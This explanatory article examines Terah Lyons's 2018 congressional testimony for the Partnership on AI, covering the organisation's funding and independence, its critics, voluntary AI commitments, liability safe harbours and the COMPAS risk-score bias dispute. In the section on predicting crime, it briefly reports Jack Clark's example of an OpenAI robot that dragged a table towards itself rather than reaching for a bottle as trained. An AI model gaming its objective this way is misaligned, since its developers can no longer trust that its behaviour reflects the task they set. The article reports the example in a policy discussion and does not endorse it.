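# Terah Lyons's 2018 testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence policy

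## The hearing, the witness and the Partnership on AI

On 18 April 2018 Terah Lyons, executive director of a nonprofit called the Partnership on AI (PAI), testified about artificial intelligence to the US House of Representatives' Subcommittee on Information Technology. Large technology companies had founded PAI about eighteen months earlier, and universities, charities and rights groups had since joined. She mainly argued that companies, researchers and civil society (organisations that are neither government nor business) have to work out together how to develop AI responsibly, because none of them can do it alone. She described PAI's work on this and offered its help. She did not ask Congress for a new law, a federal strategy or research money, and she said little about jobs.

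### The three hearings

Lyons appeared at the last of three hearings in a series called "Game Changers: Artificial Intelligence". Will Hurd, the Texas Republican who chaired the subcommittee, ran the series with Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). In *Chairman Will Hurd Opening Statement*, Hurd (2018) called the series a "deep dive" and began with how AI was developing, what people used it for, and what government stood to gain or risk by adopting it.

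The House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) lists the witnesses at the first hearing, on 14 February, as executives from the chipmakers Intel and NVIDIA, the head of the Allen Institute for AI (a research laboratory) and a computing dean from Georgia Tech. On 7 March the committee called one official each from DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying.

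The third hearing, in April, covered the remaining topic, policy. In its notice of the hearing, the House Oversight Committee summed up the series as one question about the proper role of government in the problems and opportunities that AI brings. It gave bias, ethics, global competitiveness, privacy and transparency as examples of the problems. When Hurd opened the session, he asked what both government and the private sector should be doing.

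Three other witnesses testified with Lyons, and the House Oversight Committee transcript shows that they approached the question differently. Gary Shapiro, president and chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association, wanted "light touch regulation". His trade body represented 2,200 American companies and runs the CES technology show in Las Vegas. He had already praised the hearing series in the committee's February announcement. Jack Clark, strategy and communications director of the AI laboratory OpenAI, asked government to measure AI's progress and help create international norms for its use. Ben Buchanan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center who studied how states use cyber attacks and AI, spoke about privacy, cybersecurity and the economy.

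Members were also preoccupied with Facebook. The week before, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had answered questions in Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained information about as many as 87 million Facebook users. Kelly raised the scandal in her opening remarks and again in her first question. Gerald Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, recalled Facebook staff telling him years earlier that Americans should get used to less privacy. Near the end, Hurd said the past couple of weeks had shown how many of his colleagues did not understand social media.

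All this pushed the early questioning away from Lyons and towards data protection, Buchanan's subject. She spoke twice in the first round, once to agree with Buchanan that the country lacked skilled workers and once to say that she had nothing to add. No member addressed a question to her alone until Hurd did in the second round. Facebook was one of the companies that founded PAI, but nobody asked her about that.

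### Lyons's career

Before joining PAI, Lyons worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) under President Obama, as a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer. According to the biography attached to *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), she handled AI, robotics and intelligent transport there, led the White House's work on admitting civil and commercial drones to American airspace, and advised on automated vehicles.

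Lyons's best-known work at OSTP was the White House Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a 2016 effort to collect views on AI and turn them into policy advice. OSTP asked the public for comments in June of that year. In September, Felten and Lyons (2016) reported 161 responses from individuals, academics, nonprofits and industry. They published all of them, along with an account of five public events held around the country.

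Accounts of her role differ slightly. According to her 2018 statement, she "helped establish and direct" the initiative. According to a later profile, MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*, she directed the first national AI policy strategy for the US government. Documents from the time fit the more modest account better. In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, listed her as executive secretary of its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, with Ed Felten, the deputy chief technology officer, as a co-chair. Her post was close to the drafting and organising, but more senior people were above her.

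After the White House, she held a technology policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation. The Partnership on AI named her its founding executive director in October 2017, about six months before she testified. She left the Partnership on 31 January 2021, according to Lyons and Horvitz in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. She joined the bank JPMorgan Chase in January 2024, and its *Our Team* page for 2026 lists her as a managing director and global head of artificial intelligence and data policy.

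### PAI in April 2018

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched PAI in September 2016. They said it would study AI, recommend best practices (ways of working that organisations adopt voluntarily) and help the public understand the technology. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016), a founder of the Google-owned AI company DeepMind, hoped for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". But Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the companies were at least partly trying to defuse public worry about AI while they increasingly used it to compete with one another.

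The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and the rest for academics and nonprofits. Apple joined in January 2017. IBTimes UK reported that six people from outside the industry were joining the board at the same time, which gave companies and outsiders six seats each. The outsiders included Jason Furman, formerly Obama's top economic adviser, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts.

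The Partnership on AI announced 22 new partners in May 2017 and another 21 that October, in the same announcement that introduced Lyons. It counted 31 of the 43 as nonprofit or academic organisations and 12 as companies. The new partners included Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Intel, Sony and McKinsey.

Lyons could tell Congress that PAI had more than 50 member organisations on three continents, and a board on which for-profit and nonprofit members had equal representation. That balance depended partly on PAI's classification of OpenAI, which had a representative on the board, as a nonprofit partner at the time. OpenAI also employed Clark, so two of the four witnesses that afternoon came from formally linked organisations. Three of the four witnesses at the February hearing (those from Intel, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute) also worked for PAI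 partners. Lyons did not say how much of PAI's money came from its corporate members, and no one on the subcommittee asked, though this would have been as useful to know as the number of seats.

PAI sorted its work into six themes, or "thematic pillars", and by April it had working groups on three of them:

- Safety-critical AI: systems for settings such as healthcare and transport, where people need to be sure that a machine which supplements or replaces human judgement is safe.
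- Fairness, transparency and accountability: hidden bias in data and in design choices, which can shut whole groups of people out of loans, jobs or education, and the need for systems that can explain their inferences.
- AI, labour and the economy: how automation will change work, and how to share the gains widely.

More than 120 representatives of member organisations took part. Members chose which groups to join, and each group had two chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit.

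The remaining three themes had no group yet, but Lyons told members that groups on them were "to follow soon". One theme was collaboration between people and AI systems, such as a doctor using software to reach a diagnosis sooner. Another was the influence of AI on society, where she mentioned recommendation systems that could manipulate opinion, deliberately or by accident. The last was AI for social good, in fields such as education, housing and public health. The Partnership on AI published a timeline for its tenth anniversary in 2026 that lists only one of these groups, on social and societal questions, among the first groups of 2018.

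PAI was still very new, and Lyons had no findings to present. Much of her testimony is in the future tense. She said PAI "will" offer perspectives, support outside studies and publish material on where AI research is heading.

"We would like to be clear that PAI is not a lobbying organization," Lyons wrote, adding that it did intend to be a resource to policymakers. The founders had also announced in 2016 that PAI did not intend to lobby government, and American tax law restricts how much lobbying a charity of its type may do. Shapiro, by contrast, told members that his association was "actively advocating for a number of things". The companies behind PAI could still lobby in their own names. The disclaimer probably also explains part of the testimony's vagueness, because a witness who has just disclaimed lobbying would find it awkward to ask for a particular bill.

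### How to read the record

Lyons's testimony survives as a written statement, opening remarks and answers to members. Some of these parts are better evidence of what she thought than others.

The written statement is the fullest part of Lyons's testimony. It runs to nine pages before the appendices, and Hurd evidently had it in advance, because he thanked the witnesses for their written statements before they spoke. Nearly all of it is in the first person plural. It is the main source for what PAI wanted Congress to know about itself, and the disclaimer about lobbying, the balance of the board and the 120 representatives appear nowhere else in her testimony. The government's online transcript omits these details because it leaves out the witnesses' prepared statements.

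Lyons had five minutes for her opening remarks. She took some sentences directly from her written statement and added others, a few of them bolder. She told members that researchers were increasingly asking "whether to" build some technologies as well as how. She also hoped to give policymakers and the public enough information to "hold technologists accountable". Her main example of the harm that biased data can do was criminal justice, which the written statement mentions only in lists of areas that AI might affect. These are still prepared remarks from the head of an organisation, but they show which parts of its message she chose to stress.

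Lyons comes closest to speaking for herself in her answers, but these are short and depend on what members asked, and she was careful about whose views she was giving. Twice she told Hurd that PAI had no position yet. When he asked how far off general AI was, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task where existing systems did one, she replied that she had her "own personal perspectives" but that PAI had not formulated a view and its member organisations disagreed. When he asked whether to allow what he called "pre-crime" algorithms, which courts, jails or police use to predict who will offend, she said PAI had not yet had a chance to settle a formal position.

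In both cases she answered anyway, but she was giving her own opinion, and it would be a mistake to quote it as PAI's. When she cited PAI's tenets, the eight principles that its members said they shared, she was instead reporting an agreed text. She said she had no specific comment on safe harbours, which are rules that limit the liability of firms that follow specified practices.

Some of this caution probably came from Lyons's role. A body that included both Facebook and Human Rights Watch could not set policy on the spot at a hearing, and its working groups had barely started. Lyons had been freer to speak the year before, after leaving the White House and before joining PAI. In an interview for Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017), she doubted whether the new administration was heeding the Obama team's advice to act on the jobs that AI would displace.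 She did not mention the Trump administration when she testified to the subcommittee thirteen months later.

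## Her case for cooperation between companies and civil society

Lyons could speak for every PAI member only on why PAI should exist. She wrote that each organisation had accepted the basic reason when it joined.

She called PAI a multistakeholder body, meaning an organisation in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments deliberate together. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) borrows a more demanding definition from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. In that definition, participants work towards a common goal and "consciously deal with power and conflict". PAI could hardly avoid conflict, since its members included large sellers of AI and groups that campaigned against some of their products.

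PAI chose its own subjects, but it had to rely on persuasion because it could not punish anyone or count on a government to listen. A regulator, by contrast, can make binding rules and punish companies that break them. An advisory committee, such as the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines, answers to the government that appointed it. A trade association, such as Shapiro's, speaks for companies that share a commercial interest.

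### The argument

Lyons did not set out her case in steps, but her testimony makes four claims that lead to a conclusion:

1. If a gulf opens between the people who build AI and the people it affects, the result will be less progress and more harm.
2. No single organisation or discipline can work out the answers alone.
3. A balanced body can reach independent conclusions, to which its members contribute but which none of them dictates.
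4. The research and best practices of such a body will change what developers do, and help the public hold them to account.

She concluded that Congress should support "similarly diverse and nuanced conversations" and use PAI as a resource. She also invited members of Congress to help PAI decide what to focus on.

The request was modest, but it depended on all four claims. The danger of a gulf and the limits of any one discipline are reasons to consult widely, which a regulator or a congressional committee can also do. To prefer PAI, Congress also had to believe that PAI was independent and that companies would act on its advice. Most of the later dispute has been about those last two claims.

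### The gulf between builders and the public

Lyons said more about the harm than about the lost progress. She warned that biased systems can shut people out of loans or jobs, and that projects meant to do good could hurt the communities they were supposed to help. "Good intentions too are not enough to ensure positive outcomes," she told members, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. On progress, an appendix to her statement calls trust "critical to the adoption of AI", which seems to mean that people will refuse technology they distrust. She named no technology that had stalled for this reason.

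Her critics mostly agreed about the harm but disagreed about its cause. Rodrigo Ochigame had been a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to PAI. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted talk of ethics to avoid legal restrictions. In Ochigame's view, companies will accept voluntary principles, and even laws that require technical fixes, but oppose laws that would restrict or ban a product. A policymaker whom Leibowicz interviewed said that companies have two motivations, "making money and not breaking the law".

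If the critics are right, the companies building AI already know what the public fears and have commercial reasons to go ahead anyway. Lyons could still be right that the gap between these companies and the public does damage, but more conversation would do little to close it.

### Why nobody can settle the questions alone

Lyons based the second claim on AI's effects on society being "complex and multifaceted". That is too general to test, but PAI's later work on synthetic media (images, video and audio that AI has generated or altered) offers a better example than she had in 2018. PAI published a voluntary framework for such media in February 2023. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) collects 11 organisations' accounts of how they applied it.

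TikTok reported that it would find AI-generated videos more easily if the makers of the generating tools put watermarks or other signals of origin in their output. Bumble, a dating app, said much the same about fake profile pictures, and added that the whole industry needed to support the approach. Lyons was right about the need for cooperation here, because neither company can add those signals to another company's software.

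But people who need one another's knowledge don't necessarily need one another's agreement. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned facial recognition, as The Intercept reported, without waiting for the companies that sold it to consent. A legislature can hear everyone and then decide, but a body that looks for common ground has more trouble when its members want opposite things. When the digital rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2020, it blamed "radically differing views between stakeholders" for work that it could not use.

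### Who paid for PAI, and who could take part

Lyons promised that PAI would make "independent determinations" which its partners would "never individually dictate". This wording rules out control by one company, but not by the companies as a group. Companies held half the seats on the board and nonprofits the other half, so neither group could outvote the other.

The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* repeats her sentence almost word for word and describes the safeguards behind it. The Partnership's bylaws require the even split on the board. The directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The main corporate contributions are legally charitable donations towards general costs, and companies cannot reserve them for a particular programme. The rule still allows some other corporate money. In March 2025 the Partnership announced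 a fund, launched with Microsoft, to support a new group of AI experts.

These rules make it hard for a company to buy a finding, but they cannot stop it from ending its contributions. This risk was probably greatest in PAI's early years, because its original support included multi-year grants from six donors, the five founding companies and Apple. One civil society participant told Leibowicz that PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was "just enough distance" between them. Leibowicz discloses that she works for PAI and led the two projects she studied. Because of this, and because 13 of her 23 interviewees came from organisations that had taken part in those projects, the criticism in her interviews deserves more weight than the praise.

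PAI has since raised money from philanthropies too. An earlier version of the Partnership on AI funding page, from before Facebook became Meta, already lists six philanthropic funders, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations, so *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) was out of date in describing PAI as "entirely funded by industry stakeholders". According to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), companies supplied 53% of its 2025 revenue and philanthropy 47%. Partnership on AI (2026) announced that it received another $500,000 in May 2026 from Humanity AI, a philanthropic fund.

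Lyons admitted that money also affects who can take part. Civil society groups "face unique challenges", she wrote, because work for a body like PAI is often voluntary. A large company can assign paid policy staff to a working group, while a small charity has to take someone off other work. She said PAI was developing "a full program of support and capacity-building" for these groups so that their views would not be marginalised. Nonprofit partners pay no dues, according to Leibowicz, but they still bear the larger cost of staff time.

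A California bill tested PAI's independence seven months after the hearing. S.B. 10 would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of software that scores the risk of releasing defendants before trial. PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement to the state's Judicial Council. The staff saw "room to impact this legislation", according to The Intercept, which quoted this alongside Lyons's assurance to Congress that PAI did not lobby. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the software altogether, and thought the draft treated its faults as technical problems that better data could solve. One of the colleagues wrote that no nonprofit "has any power in PAI". Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained in a private message that "they water down stuff we try to say".

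The finished report, which 30 to 40 partner organisations helped write or suggested changes to, was tougher than these complaints suggest. The Partnership on AI reported that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts it consulted thought the tools were not ready to help decide whether to detain people without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this conclusion a "meek concession", and pointed out that none of the Partnership's major companies sold such tools, so they had nothing to lose by it.

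Facial recognition was different because Amazon and Microsoft did sell it. Three other PAI members, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had led or supported bans, according to VentureBeat (2020). PAI published an educational guide to the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and would not always be "in the best position to take a stance".

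Two cases cannot prove that corporate money decided the outcome, and PAI's members disagreed so sharply about facial recognition that it might have stayed silent even without corporate funding. But PAI criticised a product that its main funders did not sell and took no side on facial recognition, which two of them sold, as one would expect if companies had a quiet veto.

### Access Now's resignation and PAI's reply

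Lyons's fourth claim was that PAI would change what developers do. She told members that its work could include research, standards, policy recommendations, guidelines or codes of conduct, none of which would be binding. In her written statement, she promised that PAI would work openly with those who disagreed with its recommendations.

When Access Now joined the Partnership on AI (PAI), about a year before it left, it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and warned that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. In its resignation letter of October 2020, Access Now said it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. It also said it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that PAI had encouraged them to consult civil society regularly.

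Access Now also wrote in the letter that it was leaving because it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and knew PAI would not support one. Better management could not have fixed that part of the disagreement. Access Now was only one of more than 100 members, and most of the others stayed. But its complaint about the companies does not depend on its view of facial recognition, and its complaint about civil society's role suggests that PAI's support for civil society groups had not solved the problem for Access Now.

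Lyons responded on PAI's behalf in an interview with VentureBeat. She said that changing industry practice "takes a lot of time" and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. She expected it would "still take us some time to really meaningfully move the needle". She saw early results in "incremental choices" by corporate members. Her example was that Facebook, Microsoft and others had taken part in a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos. She also mentioned PAI's work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved.

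That reply concedes much of the complaint. Facebook ran the deepfake competition and PAI helped to govern it, so Facebook's participation is weak evidence that PAI had changed Facebook's mind. The unnamed examples may have been better, but outsiders could not check them. VentureBeat noted that PAI also rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. This secrecy may help companies to speak frankly, but it is hard to reconcile with Lyons's promise to help the public hold technologists accountable.

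### Whether companies have changed what they do

PAI has had six more years since Lyons asked for time. Its 2025 annual report lists about 140 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab and JPMorgan Chase, where Lyons now works. Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, is not listed. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were all members in 2020 but are also missing, so PAI has lost some of its best-known critics of surveillance.

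PAI's 2025 publications include guidance on consulting the people whom AI affects, guidelines on collecting demographic data, and a study of how companies that use AI report its risks. A list of publications doesn't show whether any company behaved differently. The clearest evidence of that is an older case at DeepMind.

Partnership on AI (PAI) worked with DeepMind on the treatment of data enrichment workers, the people who label and check the data that AI systems learn from. PAI's *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind* reports that DeepMind made PAI's recommendations standard practice across the company. DeepMind (2022) says it tried the new rules on a few projects before extending them. According to PAI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, the company added a step to its review process to identify projects that use such workers, and decided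 to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash rather than gift cards or vouchers. PAI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that some researchers worried about the cost and the delay, but the company's leadership went ahead.

So PAI's guidance can change a company's conduct, in specific ways and against some internal resistance. But DeepMind helped to found PAI, the two organisations wrote the only accounts of what happened, and the changes did not threaten a product. The synthetic media framework is harder to judge because it leaves so much for its users to decide. The BBC used AI to disguise faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, while CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, decided against using AI to hide a source's identity. Leibowicz and Cardona present both as useful examples, but concede that voluntary commitments alone will not get companies to document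 their difficult decisions.

Companies' promises to governments offer a broader test. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied 16 companies that had signed eight commitments, 15 companies in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

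The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, and both belonged to PAI. The average for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although several of them had founded PAI partly to promote public understanding.

The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and some companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking indicators.

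The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. This makes it hard to credit PAI with the good scores. But it does not show that a trade association works better than a mixed body like PAI, because the Forum's members include some of the largest developers, all six were among the first to sign, and five were also in PAI when Lyons testified.

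Companies did a little better on a simpler promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 of them agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Eight had not done so by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether companies had kept them.

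None of these promises was made to PAI, so they are evidence about the voluntary approach in general. Companies seem to keep such promises only in part and unevenly, and to do least where the work is difficult or nobody can check. Binding rules might not do better, and Wang and colleagues note that there is still little evidence comparing the two approaches.

Several of the people Leibowicz interviewed thought voluntary guidance worked best as preparation for law. One participant in PAI's projects called it "an important first step", because it shows legislators where companies and critics already agree. Another, from industry, said that "without any teeth, it's very difficult". Preparing for law is a more plausible role for PAI than the one Lyons described, but it depends on a legislature passing one.

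The other half of her fourth claim, about public accountability, has fared worse. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see how openly 13 developers of large general-purpose models report their models' effects. Seven of the 13, named in Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), are PAI partners. The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their systems, but the rest of the field often lagged. The public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

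In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced a public "progress hub" and an annual report on whether responsible AI is advancing. It said the field now needed "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". PAI will invite organisations to report their own actions and results on the hub.

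## Her answers on ethical rules, bias, criminal justice and general AI

PAI had not yet made any recommendations when Lyons testified, so members could only ask her what positions it was likely to take. The most interesting questions came in the second round. Hurd asked most of them, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked one.

### Rules for ethical AI

Hurd wanted an equivalent of the laws that robots obey in *I, Robot*. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he thought the first rule would most likely be that people should be able to audit an algorithm, meaning find out how it reached a decision.

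Buchanan doubted that the panel would agree even on that. He said that the most effective systems are often the hardest to explain, and that people might not care how software diagnosed a cancer as long as it did so very well. But he thought explanations were vital where bias was a danger. Clark compared AI to disaster workers, whom we trust to improvise because of their training, even if they can only tell us afterwards that their decision seemed right. Issa played a recording of the shutdown of HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, and insisted that people must be able to query an algorithm, because judging it by outcomes alone was "not acceptable".

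Lyons said "there is no easy answer". Researchers had been working on fairness, transparency and explanation for several years, she told Hurd, and the discussion needed ethicists, lawyers and sociologists as well as computer scientists. That gave him no rule, so he asked again for contenders, even disputed ones. She pointed him to PAI's eight tenets, which Lyons had attached to her written statement. In shortened form, PAI's members said they would:

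1. Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible.
2. Educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions.
3. Support open research and discussion about AI's ethical, social, economic and legal effects.
4. Make AI research accountable to a broad range of people.
5. Include businesses, so that PAI understands the concerns of particular industries.
6. Maximise AI's benefits and deal with its problems. This covers privacy, security, reliability, the social responsibility of researchers and the interests of everyone affected. It also commits members to oppose AI that would violate human rights or international conventions.
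7. Treat it as important that people can understand and interpret how AI systems work.
8. Build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

She described these as "eight rules that govern the behavior" of members at a very broad level. Most are too loose to constrain what members do. Only the sixth prohibits anything, and it leaves each member to judge what violates human rights. Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union could both endorse all eight, even while Amazon sold facial recognition and the ACLU campaigned against it. The seventh comes closest to Hurd's rule about auditing, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to give up an accurate cancer detector that nobody can explain.

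Lyons seems to have known this. She told Hurd that a central project for PAI was working out how to "operationalize" the tenets so that developers could practise them "on the ground". Before a commitment to privacy can guide an engineer, for example, someone has to decide what data a product may collect, how long the company may keep it and who will check. Those decisions cost money, and organisations that agree on privacy as a principle may well disagree about them. The rules that DeepMind later adopted for its data workers are roughly the kind of thing she had in mind.

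### Safe harbours

Issa asked whether Congress should limit liability for companies that follow good practice. Shapiro was in favour, citing the law that capped a credit card holder's liability at $50, which he credited with persuading people to stop relying on cash. But he admitted that such a safe harbour for AI would be "a very difficult thing to do", especially for privacy.

When Issa asked whether anyone objected to the idea of safe harbours and "best practices", Lyons said she had no comments on safe harbours specifically but supported best practices. She said the field needed "guardrails" and that nobody could work them out without policymakers.

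Her caution made sense. PAI existed to write best practices, and a safe harbour could have made its guidance legally valuable, but it would also have given PAI's corporate members a reason to want that guidance weak.

Buchanan warned, though not about PAI, that companies and government might agree on practices that were not "anywhere near best practices" and think their work was done. He would support a safe harbour only for practices that really protected privacy and security, and he thought such practices were a long way off.

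Issa answered with the story of a man who lost a limb to a roughly 50-year-old lathe and sued its maker. He argued that Congress should judge a product by the standards of the time it was made, since nobody expects a Model T to be as safe as a new car. He limited this argument to products that the maker no longer owns or controls. It is a fair argument about lathes, but many AI companies run their systems on their own computers and keep changing them after release.

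A later California bill, SB 813 by state senator Jerry McNerney, resembled Issa's idea. The March 2025 version would have let the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025), made much the same objection as Buchanan. It argued that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers, and safety would become a "check-the-box" exercise. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

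That April, McNerney agreed to weaken the protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed any protection from liability. The trade group TechNet, which had always opposed the bill, then complained that it "lacks clear incentives".

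SB 813 became law in September 2026. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no company has to undergo an audit, and in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it hardly provides a safe harbour. A group of consumer lawyers pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

Buchanan's other worry, that the practices were not ready, still had some merit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes four trade associations that called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive standards. They were opposing another auditing bill, so they had a reason to describe the system as weak. But if they were right, a legal shield based on audits would have protected companies for passing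 audits that lacked comprehensive standards.

### Where bias comes from

Hurd asked Buchanan how to detect bias, and whether it could come from an algorithm as well as from data. Buchanan thought that in many cases nobody was detecting bias, and that much of the work was defining it first. Clark suggested testing each system on the people least represented in the place that would use it, and bringing a wider range of people into the field.

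Lyons then joined in without being asked and gave probably her most useful answer of the afternoon. She said bias arises in the data that goes into a system, in the algorithm itself, and in the outcomes. She linked bias in the algorithm to who builds it. She used "outcomes" to mean harm to at-risk communities that have no part in developing the technology.

A pretrial risk score, for example, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A judge may consult it when deciding whether to release someone. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product then sold by Northpointe. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, reported that COMPAS drew on 137 questions about a defendant, none of them about race.

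Leaving out race does not keep bias out of the data. Risk scores depend on arrest records, and arrests are a poor measure of crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will have longer records for the same behaviour, and the software will rate them as riskier.

The developers then decide whether an arrest for driving with an expired licence counts as reoffending, and how high a score must be before a judge sees the words "high risk". Developers who have never known anyone held in jail before trial may not notice how that cutoff affects defendants.

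A defendant whom the software wrongly rates as dangerous may wait for trial in jail and lose a job or a home, without having had a say in the software's design.

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, measured those outcomes for ProPublica. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS made different mistakes about black and white defendants:

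| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who did reoffend, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because it was about equally reliable for both races. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a judge could read a high score in much the same way for either race. ProPublica answered that things looked this way to the judges who used the product, but "very different" to people it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

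Both sides had their numbers right, and an example shows how that is possible. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 300 will. Suppose a score flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, which is about 17% of the 700 who would not reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

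When the groups reoffend at different rates, only a score with perfect predictions can make all of these rates equal. That difference may not explain the whole gap in Broward County, though. When Larson and colleagues compared black and white defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later offending, the black defendants were still 77% more likely to get a higher score for violent crime.

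ProPublica also made a mistake assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year reoffending rate in the dataset was 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting this changes how often a high score is right, which is the measure Northpointe relied on. But it has little effect on the error rates in the table, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

An investigator can look for bias in the three places Lyons named, but Buchanan was right that bias has to be defined first. Better data and a more diverse team would both help, but someone would still have to choose between Northpointe's definition of fairness and ProPublica's.

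### Predicting crime

Hurd's last question but one was whether to allow "pre-crime" algorithms at all.

Shapiro said that whether to use predictive tools depended on the risk. He thought they made sense in airport security but perhaps not in decisions to release prisoners, given the country's history of treating races differently. Clark described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. The robot learned to drag the table towards itself instead. He said a system that predicts crime might be making equally strange decisions, with no easy way to find out.

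Buchanan was the most worried. He repeated a description of machine learning as "money laundering for bias", meaning that it makes a prejudiced process look impartial. He recommended ProPublica's reporting to Hurd and said that using secret commercial software to sentence people should cause "extreme concern".

PAI had no position to give, so Lyons shared her own concern that people take technology out of its original context and apply it where it may not belong. She thought any discussion of these tools had to consider the communities they affect, especially in criminal justice, but she did not say whether she would allow them.

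Congress passed the First Step Act later that year without waiting for an answer. The Act required the Attorney General to develop a new risk assessment system for federal prisons by July 2019.

The Partnership on AI later took a position in its April 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which grew out of its work on California's bail bill. It found the tools unready for decisions to detain people without individual hearings. It also set out ten requirements and said existing tools did not meet most of them. For example, the data must measure what the tool is meant to predict, developers must measure and reduce bias in their models, and outsiders must be able to examine the design and the training data. Places that use a tool must keep checking its results. These requirements cover all three sources of bias Lyons had identified.

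The most useful part of the report may be its discussion of what to compare the tools with. No tool can be perfectly fair, the Partnership on AI argued, partly because there are "highly defensible but incompatible definitions of fairness". Many experts ask instead whether a tool does better than judges do now. But the people the Partnership consulted widely preferred a harder test: whether the tool does better than other reforms would. A county's software might predict missed court dates better than its judges do, for instance, but still fail this test if text message reminders would get more people to court at lower cost.

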